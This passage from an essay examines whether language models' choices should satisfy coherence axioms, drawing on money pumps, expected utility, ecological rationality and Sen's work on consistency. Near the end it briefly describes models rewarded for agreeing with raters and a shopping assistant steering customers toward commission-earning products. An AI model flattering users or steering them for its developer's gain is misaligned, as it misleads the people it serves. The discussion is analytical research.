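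The two purchases in the example might still be consistent, however, if the value of money can depend on the weather. The model could be buying for someone with a leaking roof, who badly needs the first few hundred dollars if it rains and has little use for more. The violation would then be an artifact of the standard, meaning that it disappears under another defensible norm, description of the options or way of measuring. Andrews acknowledges this problem. Full expected utility also excludes agents that prefer known risks to unknown ones, and he notes that some people might want this trait in a system facing real uncertainty. Weaker sets of axioms allow it and have their own representation theorems. A failed test therefore shows that no objective of the tested kind fits, and someone has to decide which kinds to allow.

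Andrews also proposes using these tests to train models. A computer generates choice problems, the model answers them, and the computer measures how far the answers are from satisfying the axioms. Training then adjusts the model to reduce that distance. For budget choices, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's index, so the model that scored 0.8 on meat and tomatoes would get a penalty of 0.2. Nobody has to label any answer as right or wrong. Training also penalizes inconsistent answers to different wordings of the same problem, and a second model could search for problems on which the first is likely to fail.

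If the penalty fell to zero, the model's choices on those problems would fit some objective, but nobody would have chosen that objective. It could be a terrible one, so Andrews says other training signals remain essential. The budget penalty also can't distinguish a considered ranking from a habit such as always spending half the points on each good.

Andrews reports no training runs of his own. The closest evidence he cites for budget choices is a 2026 study by Aguiar and Kashaev, who found that a forecasting model predicted consumers' choices substantially better after they trained it on artificial data that satisfied GARP. The study shows that coherent data can help a model predict consumers' choices, but not that the penalty would improve a model's own choices.

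### Predicting the next choice

Ajayi and colleagues base their case for coherence on trust. To trust an autonomous agent, they say, you need to be confident that its values are reasonable and that its choice in one situation helps predict its choice in another. Without that predictability, an agent could choose acceptably every time anyone checked, and the checks would still give no assurance about the next case. This matters for AI because nobody can test a model in every situation where people will use it.

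Suppose a model prefers a treaty that ends a border war to the discovery of a new planet. If the treaty also brought the prisoners home, the model should still prefer it to the planet. If it switches to the planet, its preferences form a cycle: it prefers the original treaty to the planet, the better treaty to the original, and the planet to the better treaty. Ajayi and colleagues found reversals of this kind, which a utility function fitted to the original list of outcomes would not have predicted.

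Coherence lets an observer predict many of a model's choices from far fewer answers. If a model has a strict ranking of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes and answers the same way each time it is asked, an observer can work out its answers to all 124,750 pairs from fewer than 4,000 well-chosen comparisons. Without transitivity, an observer could know the answers to all but one of the pairs and still have no basis for predicting the last. If the model's preferences also satisfy continuity and independence, an observer can use 500 utilities to predict its choice between any two of the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes.

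Still, a utility function is only one kind of pattern. The woman choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments has cyclic preferences, but someone who knew how she compared balls of each colour could predict her choices between new boxes. Ajayi and colleagues say only that coherence is "probably" necessary for trust outside the situations a model was trained on, and that qualification seems right. Their argument counts against models whose choices follow no pattern that anyone can find. The axioms describe an especially simple pattern, so it makes sense to look for that one first.

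### Pressure to become coherent

Incoherence might also be unstable. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a software assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to buy one for $5 a week, agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when $5 would have bought the ordinary membership. If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs the two inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting something it cares about and has a reason to change how it weighs them.

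Grace thinks the pressure toward coherence can also come from an agent's makers, or from competition with agents that waste less. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the original with less internal conflict. An agent that was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Grace guesses that more coherent agents will usually pursue their goals more forcefully, because an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it achieves less than one that picks a side.

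AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, face likely losses large enough to make the problem a priority, see those losses as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent may not see its losses that way. The academic regarded each of the dean's trades as an improvement, so she could conclude that the $60 was well spent.

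A language model in ordinary use can't meet the last condition. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it answers questions, so even if it notices a cycle in its preferences, it will still tend to give the same answers in the next conversation. Grace's argument about self-repair therefore doesn't apply to such a model. The model may still limit the damage within a conversation, for example by remembering that it has already given up contract A and refusing to buy it back. But its preferences would remain circular, and an observer who saw only its trades would overestimate its coherence.

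The model's makers can change its weights, but their reasons are different. As AI Impacts points out, makers want a system's preferences to match their own, and it isn't clear that they have any further reason to make those preferences coherent. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. An AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent, but you would still want to change it. You might also ignore a cycle in its preferences among outcomes that never come up in its work.

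Training that rewards success should remove preference cycles that reduce the model's reward, but may well leave others in place. If so, this pressure probably doesn't explain the orderly rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found, since it is hard to imagine a training task in which a model trades between outcomes as unrelated as kayaks and asteroid strikes. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and observes that people still violate expected utility in the pair of choices called the Allais paradox, despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

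In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a different reason to model a very intelligent machine as coherent. If its preferences are circular only because avoiding this would take too much computation, people won't be able to detect the circularity either, so it may make sense to treat the machine as if it had a consistent ranking. This doesn't apply to the models researchers have tested so far, whose inconsistencies show up in short multiple-choice questions.

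### The objection that any behaviour maximises something

Grace was responding to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that expected utility by itself says nothing about how an agent will behave. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

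Whatever the robot does, it gets the highest possible utility. The academic can be counted as coherent in the same way, since she may have wanted the history in which she swapped contracts three times and gave the dean $60. Preferences over histories aren't always absurd. As Grace notes, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris.

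If we can always include the agent's past and its own actions in the outcomes, no choices can violate the axioms, and a failed test can't show that no objective fits. Transitivity constrains an agent only if the same outcome can appear in more than one choice, and a complete history never appears twice. For the axioms to rule anything out, we have to restrict what counts as a different outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as objects of non-instrumental preference, meaning things an agent cares about for their own sake. This definition leaves out details that don't matter to the agent, but it still allows an agent to care about twitching at exactly the right moments. Gustafsson proposes a stricter rule, under which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

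One of Schwarz's exercises shows why the rule can't ignore context. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go to the mountains, because the mountains frighten him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is the mountains. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home counts as the same outcome in both comparisons. Maurice can reasonably distinguish staying at home out of cowardice from staying at home to avoid museums, and treating them as two outcomes removes the cycle.

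Gustafsson allows Maurice to care about cowardice, but he doesn't allow the academic to defend herself in a similar way, by saying that having A with $20 less is worse when she could have kept A for free. He argues that it is irrational to care about this difference, so the two outcomes are the same and the money pump still works. The pump also requires that she want more money, or more of some other resource, whatever else happens. If she enjoyed bribing the dean, she wouldn't have lost anything.

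These restrictions make coherence norms less purely formal than they first appear. Under Gustafsson's rule, someone must decide which differences it is reasonable to care about before three answers can be identified as a cycle. That decision is easy in the case of the twitching robot but harder in Maurice's. A defender of coherence can accept this and still argue that applying the standard takes far less judgment than evaluating an agent's goals directly.

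Grace instead replies to Shah that an agent could have the twitching robot's utility function, but that an agent that starts with ordinary preferences and becomes more coherent is unlikely to end up with it. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Suppose two parked cars each have a couple inside. One couple is happily spending time together, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a conflict, and their car will probably move once they settle it.

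It is harder to say what inside a machine corresponds to the couple. Grace tentatively suggests that something is a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But this defines preferences by behaviour again, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on Grace's essay. Until someone has a better account of internal preferences, the standard has to rely mostly on the restriction on outcomes.

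Researchers who experiment on language models impose that restriction when they write the options. Mazeika and colleagues use the sentence "You receive a kayak" in every comparison and treat it as the same outcome. But a model may interpret the sentence differently depending on the alternative. The kayak looks like a prize when the alternative is $5,000, but it may imply that an asteroid missed when the alternative is an asteroid strike. A researcher who finds a cycle can test for this by writing the suspected difference into the options, as Gustafsson does with Maurice's cowardice, and asking again.

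## The case for success in the world as the standard

To write a suspected difference into the options, a researcher has to know something about what the chooser wants and what situation it is in. Some psychologists think that anyone who knows this much should ask instead whether this way of choosing gets the chooser what it wants. They apply an ecological norm, which judges ways of choosing by measures of success such as how accurate people's judgments are, how healthy or rich they become and, for animals, whether they survive and reproduce.

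### From Simon to ecological rationality

The view goes back to Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time, information and computing power. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors. A rule of thumb that looks careless by itself may work very well where people use it, so an observer has to examine both the mind and the environment.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence, the consistency of a person's judgments with one another, from correspondence, the match between a judgment and the facts (Polonioli, 2015, *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*). A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 30% chance is coherent. Her forecasts correspond to the facts if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives those odds.

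Hammond hoped the distinction between coherence and correspondence would help rival schools of research learn from each other. Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators in Berlin used it to argue against coherence as the standard of rationality. They also broadened "correspondence" well beyond accuracy to include speed, using little information, and biological fitness. Polonioli thinks the two terms now mean too many things and would rather contrast "rule-based" with "goal-based" rationality.

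Arkes and colleagues illustrate the difference with beliefs about AIDS. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. A second person who is 99.9% sure that it does, and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but only this person would hand out antiretroviral drugs. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held something like the coherent view, and an estimated 330,000 people died because it failed to provide timely treatment.

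Gigerenzer also argues that the axioms can't tell anyone how to decide outside "small worlds", and he thinks most important decisions are outside them. The term comes from Leonard Savage, who published his own axioms for expected utility in 1954 and restricted them to problems in which the agent knows every state the world could be in and every consequence of each action. A lottery is a small world, but playing chess and planning a picnic, Savage's own examples, are not. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many to examine, and nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. A question that offers a language model a 50% chance of $100 is a small world, so the argument doesn't count against testing models on stated gambles. It has more force against tests in which the model must work out the odds or the possible outcomes itself.

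Outside small worlds, Gigerenzer recommends heuristics, which are simple rules that use only part of the available information. A politician who wants to tour the 50 largest American cities has about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes and can't compare them all. But if she always goes to the nearest city she hasn't visited, her route will usually be reasonably short. Gigerenzer calls a heuristic "ecologically rational" to the extent that it suits its environment.

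### How a heuristic fits its environment

A heuristic called take-the-best shows what this fit consists of. Suppose you have to say which of two cities is larger, and you know whether each one is a capital, has an airport and has a university. Each of these facts is a cue. A cue's validity is

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs of cities in which the cue points to the larger city and W is the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which the cue doesn't distinguish the cities don't count. Take-the-best starts with the most valid cue. If only one city is a capital, you pick that city and stop. If both or neither are capitals, you go on to the next cue.

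The obvious alternative to take-the-best is to give every cue a weight and add up the weights for each city. Suppose that in one environment the right weights are 4 for being a capital, 2 for an airport and 1 for a university. A capital with no airport or university scores 4, and a non-capital with both scores 3, so the sum favours the capital, as take-the-best does. With these weights, the two methods always agree when take-the-best finds a difference, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. In an environment where the right weights were 4, 3 and 2, the city with an airport and a university would score 5, and take-the-best would wrongly choose the capital.

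Environments of the first kind seem common. Arkes and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Özgür Şimşek of 51 environments. At least one of three conditions that make the two methods agree held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. People also have to estimate the weights from experience. With few examples and a lot of noise, the weighted sum tends to fit chance patterns in the sample, so the heuristic often predicts better. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, note that the weighted sum does better when there are many examples and little noise.

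Arkes and colleagues write that rules like take-the-best can lead to systematic intransitivities, but take-the-best itself never produces a cycle, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. Cycles can arise when someone tries to improve the rule. Thorstad's example is a buyer choosing between cars, all with automatic transmission, who cares about price first and safety second. If she applied the rule strictly, she would buy a much less safe car to save a dollar. So she decides to ignore price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of one star or less.

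| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Between A and B, she ignores the $400 difference in price and picks A for safety. Between B and C, she ignores the $800 difference and picks B for safety. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so between those two she picks C. Her new rule has given her cyclic preferences, even though it is better than the strict one.

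### What incoherence costs people

Arkes and colleagues offer four arguments that coherence can't be a universal standard. First, there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that they fail to learn when it does. Second, rules that serve an agent well can produce incoherent choices. Third, full coherence is often impossible. Fourth, when coherence matters, it is because it serves some other aim.

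For the argument about cost, a search of the research literature found 107 articles on intransitive preferences and money pumps, none of which showed anyone being continually exploited because of intransitive choices. It found another 1,036 on preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four of these tested whether a reversal cost anyone money.

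A reversal can be expensive. Suppose a woman with $2 prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, leaving her $3 in debt. She then swaps B for his ticket A, because she prefers A. Finally, he buys A back for $3, which clears her debt but leaves her with no ticket and no money.

The four studies put people through trades like these. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren's study, 33% of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after nine. In a group that Chu and Chu studied, the number of reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three trades. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that reversals stayed about as frequent but cost people 39% less on average.

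These results support the claim that people learn, but they also show that reversals cost people money until they do. This is roughly what we would expect from Grace's argument about pressure toward coherence. When no trader exploits their reversals, people seem to learn less reliably. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden ran six rounds with real money and no such trades, and reversals did not become less common. Learning from losses is also the part of the argument that applies least well to a language model with fixed weights, because the model starts every conversation in the same state.

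Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people does not show that it is harmless. Many researchers assumed the harm and never looked for it, and others may have looked, found none and not published. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, and they thought only one was worth a closer look. In that study people placed bets that broke a rule of probability, but nobody tested whether they would have kept doing so after losing money. For preference reversals, then, the evidence on harm consists of four experiments, however many articles the search turned up.

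The search also didn't cover some of the axioms. Arkes and colleagues looked at 200 publications on "independence" and found no evidence that violating it leaves people worse off, but they mean the rule that adding a third option to a menu shouldn't reverse the ranking of the first two. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name is about mixing gambles. They didn't search for publications on completeness.

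The lack of money pumps in practice doesn't refute Gustafsson either, since he argues only that cyclic preferences are irrational. It is evidence against recommending coherence as a way to avoid losses.

Coherence might instead be useful as a sign that someone's beliefs are true. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer tested this by asking 125 academics (133 in Gigerenzer's later account), nearly all economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. The questions were how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, how often it gives a false alarm, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer. The first three answers determine the fourth by Bayes' rule. For example, someone who says that 10% of men have the disease, and that the test flags 80% of those men and 20% of the rest, must put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 31%. The researchers measured how consistent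 each economist's answers were and how close they were to the medical evidence. The correlation between the two was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

This is one study of one medical question, but the same thing could easily happen elsewhere, because consistency requires only that errors fit together. Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers allowed for income, success at school and attitudes to risk.

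### The forager with intransitive choices

The example that defenders of ecological rationality use most comes from *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007). An animal is trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, burns one unit in each period, and dies if its reserves reach zero. In each period it must feed at one of two patches. At the patch it chooses, it finds two units of food with probability p, and a predator kills it with probability q.

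| Patch | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal is most likely to survive if it picks B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C is better than B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. The other two choices depend on how well the animal could recover from a run of bad luck. In each period its reserves go up by one with probability p and down by one otherwise. If it starts with 15 units and always feeds at the same patch, its chance of starving before its reserves are full is roughly ((1 − p)/p)¹⁵. This is about 1 in 14 million for patch C and about 5% for patch B. So when A and C are available, the animal can feed at A, where there are no predators, and go to C only if its reserves get low. When A and B are available, it should feed at B while its reserves are still high, because it can't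 count on B to restore them once they are low. Houston and colleagues say that the patch the animal doesn't choose can act as insurance.

Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal in this position would be worse off if it obeyed transitivity. Boudry and colleagues reply that it never violated transitivity, because feeding at A with C to fall back on is a different option from feeding at A with only B to fall back on. Once an observer describes the options this way, the cycle disappears. Houston and colleagues similarly argue that the choices look intransitive only to an observer who treats each one as a preference for one patch over another, rather than as part of a strategy for the whole winter.

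The reply seems right. The animal is maximising a single quantity throughout, its chance of survival, as a defender of expected utility would recommend. Even Gustafsson's strict rule for telling outcomes apart allows the distinction, since it is hardly irrational to care about starving. But Arkes and colleagues also make a narrower claim that the reply doesn't refute, which is that the three choices alone don't show whether the animal is behaving sensibly. The observer also needs to know its reserves, the odds at each patch and what will be available later. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point with the example of a dinner guest who politely refuses the last apple but would take one from a fuller basket.

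*Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) describes a shopper whose inconsistency is harder to explain away by relabelling the options. She prefers item a to b, and b to c. Her catalogue is long and she has little time, so she compares only the first and last items and buys the one she prefers. If the catalogue opens with c and ends with b, she buys b, although a was in it. If it opens with a and ends with c, she buys a, although b was in it. So she has chosen b over a and a over b from the same set of goods. The shortcut may still be useful if the time it saves matters more than the better purchases she misses.

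Her preferences are transitive even though her choices conflict, which is a problem for anyone who defines preference as choice. Her case is less useful for defending a language model that changes its answer when a researcher swaps two options, because the first and last items are then the only items, and the model has read both.

### Coherence that is out of reach, and coherence that pays

Arkes and colleagues argue that full coherence is often unattainable. They imagine someone who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Checking all 3,000 beliefs against one another would mean comparing 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the six-plus years they state, but that is still far more checking than anyone does. Checking pairs also isn't enough, since three beliefs can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Gigerenzer makes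 the same argument about preferences. Ranking the billion or so websites that existed in 2016 by comparing every pair would take on the order of 10¹⁸ comparisons.

These numbers are evidence that coherence is hard to verify, but an agent can be coherent without verifying it. The program that picks the alphabetically first word is coherent over the whole dictionary without comparing any pair in advance. The argument works better against agents whose judgments come from many sources, as people's do, and who would have to find and repair each conflict separately. A language model trained on text by millions of people may well be such an agent.

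Arkes and colleagues also argue that conflicting goals can make coherence impossible. Their example is Daniel Merenstein, a doctor in Virginia who explained the benefits and harms of the PSA test to a patient, who declined it and later died of prostate cancer. The patient's family sued, and a court found Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to every male patient, although he didn't believe it was best for them. He could not both follow the evidence and protect himself from lawsuits.

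This painful dilemma doesn't violate the axioms. They allow an agent to have any number of goals, as long as it can decide how much of one is worth how much of another. A doctor who trades his patients' interests against his own legal risk at a steady rate is coherent, even if his priorities are bad. He violates completeness only if he can't settle on any rate.

The remaining argument is more favourable to coherence. Male *A. burtoni* fish fight over territory, and they can work out a rival's rank by watching others fight. A fish that sees X beat Y, and knows that Y is stronger than itself, can use transitive reasoning to infer that it should avoid X, which saves it from injuries.

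Consistency in law protects defendants. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 27 legal professionals and 127 law students two realistic rape cases in which the main evidence was a DNA match. When the files gave the reliability of the match as conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals voted to convict, compared with 32% when the files gave the same information as counts of people. A defendant's fate shouldn't depend on which expert testifies, so courts have a reason to use one format, preferably the one more people understand. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that screens job applicants. If it ranks an applicant differently because her CV describes the same experience in different words, the inconsistency is unfair to her even if nobody makes money from it.

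### Aims and luck

Success can serve as a standard only if there is an aim to measure it against. For a belief about city sizes, the aim is obviously accuracy. But Polonioli reports that some researchers think preferences have no correspondence criterion, because there is no fact for a preference to match. Polonioli thinks other measures could be used instead. For example, biologists can ask whether an animal's mate preferences help it leave offspring. But he admits that psychologists disagree about what a goal is, and that different answers would lead to very different views of rationality.

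Having several aims creates a further difficulty. Suppose one heuristic is more accurate, another is faster and a third needs less information. To say which is best, someone has to weigh accuracy, speed and the amount of information needed against one another, and if the resulting ranking is circular, no heuristic is best. So researchers using the ecological standard still need a coherent ranking to compare results. Boudry and colleagues make the related point that researchers use probability theory and statistics to show that heuristics work, and that, given an agreed goal, it is rational by ordinary standards to prefer the method that reaches it more often.

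Berg and Gigerenzer reasonably answer that the axioms are so permissive about aims that economists have used them to rationalise suicide, addiction, ethnic hatred and war. Researchers can't use a standard with no content to tell a good life from a disastrous one, so they have to bring in aims from somewhere to say anything useful about how well people are doing.

Luck is a problem too, because a drunk driver who gets home safely has still made a bad decision. The decision theorists John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa therefore call it an error to judge decisions by how things turn out. In ecological rationality, Gigerenzer and his colleagues evaluate a rule by how often it succeeds across an environment rather than by single outcomes, and driving home drunk does badly by that measure. This method needs a well-defined set of cases to average over, and the verdict may change with the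 set. Take-the-best might work well for German cities and badly for villages. When the future differs from every case on record, a good average gives less assurance, and this is the kind of uncertainty that Gigerenzer says the axioms can't handle.

### Whether limited agents should be as coherent as they can

Even if nobody can be fully coherent, people might still have reason to get as close as possible. The philosopher Julia Staffel defends this view with mathematical results about degrees of belief. Suppose you give rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance. The nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between your probabilities and the truth, counting what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0:

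| | 70% and 50% | 65% and 45% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.34 | 0.325 | 0.32 |
| It stays dry | 0.74 | 0.725 | 0.72 |

Moving to the coherent pair makes you more accurate whatever the weather, and moving halfway already helps. Staffel shows that this holds in general for a range of reasonable measures. It holds even for someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't. Her beliefs are better than the Mbeki government's, but 99.45% and 0.55% would be better still.

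This doesn't contradict the finding about economists and PSA tests. Staffel's results compare one person's beliefs before and after a repair, while the study compared different people, some of whom were consistently wrong. It is possible that every inconsistent economist would have become more accurate by making the smallest repair, and that the most consistent economist would still have been the least accurate.

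Thorstad accepts these results but says they leave out what people may lose by becoming more coherent. People can't edit their beliefs directly, so they have to change the methods that produce them, and a more coherent method may be a worse one. The car buyer can get rid of her cycle by returning to the strict rule, but then she will again give up any amount of safety to save a dollar.

In another of his examples, a shopper carefully compares two breakfast cereals, then keeps buying the same one out of habit and compares again only occasionally. Over the months her usual brand, Mighty Muesli, shrinks and gets more expensive. One week she buys it as usual, and the next week she compares again and switches to Good Granola. Neither product has changed between the two weeks, so her choices conflict. She could avoid this by always using a cruder rule, such as buying whichever tastes better, but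 then she would never notice that Mighty Muesli had become a bad buy. Thorstad concludes that limited agents often ought to accept some incoherence to make better decisions, though he doesn't think coherence and good decisions always conflict.

How much incoherence this excuses depends on how limited the agent is. The car buyer could avoid both the cycle and the bad purchases by weighing price against safety for every car, but that takes effort. The effort is considerable for a person comparing fifty cars on twenty features, but it is little excuse for a language model comparing three cars on two features. Tak and colleagues found that models obey the axioms more often when they reason first, which suggests that some of the models' violations are shortcuts they could avoid.

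### Whose success would count for a language model

Biologists can measure success by survival and reproduction, but language models have no equivalent measure. Boudry and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds robots to live on a distant planet and gives them simple rules that suit the conditions there. The robots do well because of the engineer's foresight, without understanding why. Developers of language models, by contrast, don't write most of a model's rules. Training selects whatever earns reward, much as natural selection keeps whatever helps an animal reproduce, without anyone needing to foresee the result.

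If success is judged in the training environment, a model succeeds by earning reward. If the people who rate its answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, agreeing is a well-adapted heuristic. But it is a bad heuristic for a user who wants the model to find the mistakes in a business plan. Boudry and colleagues note that evolved heuristics fail in the same way when people use them outside the environments in which those heuristics evolved.

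Measuring success in deployment would be closer to what most people care about, but a single model is used in thousands of settings by people who want different things. The developer and the user may also disagree about what counts as success. A shopping assistant that steers customers toward products that earn its developer a commission could succeed for the developer and fail the customers while having perfectly transitive preferences. For an adviser, the user's aims seem to be the natural measure of success, within limits that protect other people. But success by that measure would show how well the model works as a tool, and would show little about whether it has aims of its own.

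To measure success against a model's own aims, a researcher would first have to know what those aims are. Mazeika and colleagues ask models to choose between outcomes because nobody knows this yet. There is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak to $5,000, so an ecological test has no standard to compare the model's choice with. Coherence is more useful for this purpose, even if Arkes and colleagues are right that it is a poor guide to how well people live.

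The environment of a deployed model also includes people who might exploit it, and the evidence from humans may understate that risk. Someone who discovers a cycle in one person's preferences can use it only on that person, who will probably notice after a few losses. Every copy of a language model has the same weights, so a cycle found in one conversation may work in millions of others, and the model won't have learned from the earlier losses. Researchers have to test models to find out whether anyone could profit this way in practice, because the 107 articles are about people.

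## The view that consistency depends on aims and circumstances

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that an observer can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". People who argue about whether inconsistent choices do any harm usually assume they can tell which choices are inconsistent.

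This view differs from both the coherence view and the ecological view. Sen claims that nobody can usefully compare choices with one another before saying what the chooser is trying to do.

The statements "the basket is empty" and "the basket is not empty" contradict each other no matter who says them or why. But a person can take an apple on one occasion and leave it on another, and these two actions conflict only if something the person wants or believes calls for the same action both times.

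### The last apple

Sen's best-known example is the polite dinner guest. When the fruit basket reaches him, it holds one apple. He would like it, but he thinks it rude to take the last one, so he takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, he would have taken one.

The guest violates a rule called Property Alpha. It requires that if someone chooses an option from a menu, they also choose it from any shorter version of the menu that still includes it. If C(S) is the option someone chooses from menu S, the rule is

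if x = C(S) and x ∈ T ⊆ S, then x = C(T)

Anyone who always picks the top item in a fixed ranking without ties satisfies Property Alpha, because the best item on a long list is also the best on any shorter list that includes it. No such ranking can therefore account for choices that violate the property. Let n be taking nothing, and let a and b be the two apples. The guest violates Property Alpha because he chooses a from {n, a, b} but n from {n, a}, where a is still available.

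Few people would call this guest irrational. But suppose another guest makes the same two choices, and he doesn't care about manners and only wants to eat as much fruit as he can. He has made a mistake, even though an observer who recorded only the choices couldn't tell the two men apart.

Sen's example compares choices from longer and shorter menus, but Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version that needs only pairs, the format most tests of language models use. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when she offers you both apples, you politely take the small one, so your three choices form a cycle.

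A menu can also give the chooser information. In Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 example, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he takes this as a sign of a good chef and switches to steak. Some defenders of Property Alpha reply that they meant it to apply only when a change of menu tells the chooser nothing new about how desirable the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions whether anyone can identify those changes without relying on a rule of the same kind. The reply also fits the diner's case better than the guest's, because knowing that an apple is the last one tells the guest nothing about how it tastes.

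Some theorems that economists have proved using rules like Property Alpha can be kept without those rules. Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of turning individual rankings into a group's choices can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Sen proved an extension of Arrow's theorem that doesn't require the group's choices to be internally consistent.

### Describing the options more finely

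A defender of Property Alpha can answer that the observer described the guest's options badly. When the basket holds two apples, he takes "an apple, leaving one for someone else". When it holds one, he could only take "the last apple". On this description, the option he chose from two apples isn't available when there is only one, so his choices don't violate Property Alpha.

The trouble is that this method can remove any violation. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If buying Fiat instead of Renault and buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen count as different options, his ranking is

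Fiat instead of Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat instead of Volkswagen

where ≻ means "is preferred to". The cycle has gone, and the same step would remove any other cycle. If observers may divide options without limit, transitivity rules out nothing, just as it rules out nothing for Shah's twitching robot.

The philosopher John Broome invented the example of Maurice, whose preferences run in a circle through home, Rome and the mountains. Broome also proposed a limit on how finely outcomes can be divided. Under his principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In a second version, observers may divide outcomes as finely as they like, but the chooser must be indifferent between the parts unless they differ in such a way. Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart is very similar.

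Broome's limit gives sensible answers in the easy cases. Cowardice can make staying at home worse, so Maurice has good grounds for treating it as two different outcomes. Taking the last apple leaves other people without one, so the guest's redescription is legitimate too. But a Fiat share pays the same return whatever else Herb could have bought, so his preferences still form a cycle.

Accepting this limit concedes a lot to Sen. Many decision theorists hold a view they trace to David Hume, that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. As Mamou reconstructs the argument, Broome thinks they can't stop transitivity from becoming empty, because telling Herb that he must be indifferent between his two ways of buying Fiat means calling a single preference irrational. So Broome, like Sen, needs something besides the choices to find an inconsistency.

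Broome and Sen still disagree about where judgment is needed. Broome keeps transitivity as a rule for everyone and uses judgment to describe the options. His outside standard is also stricter, because it depends on what really makes an outcome better or worse, while Sen's refers to objectives, values or norms. The two standards would differ for someone who sincerely cares about something silly.

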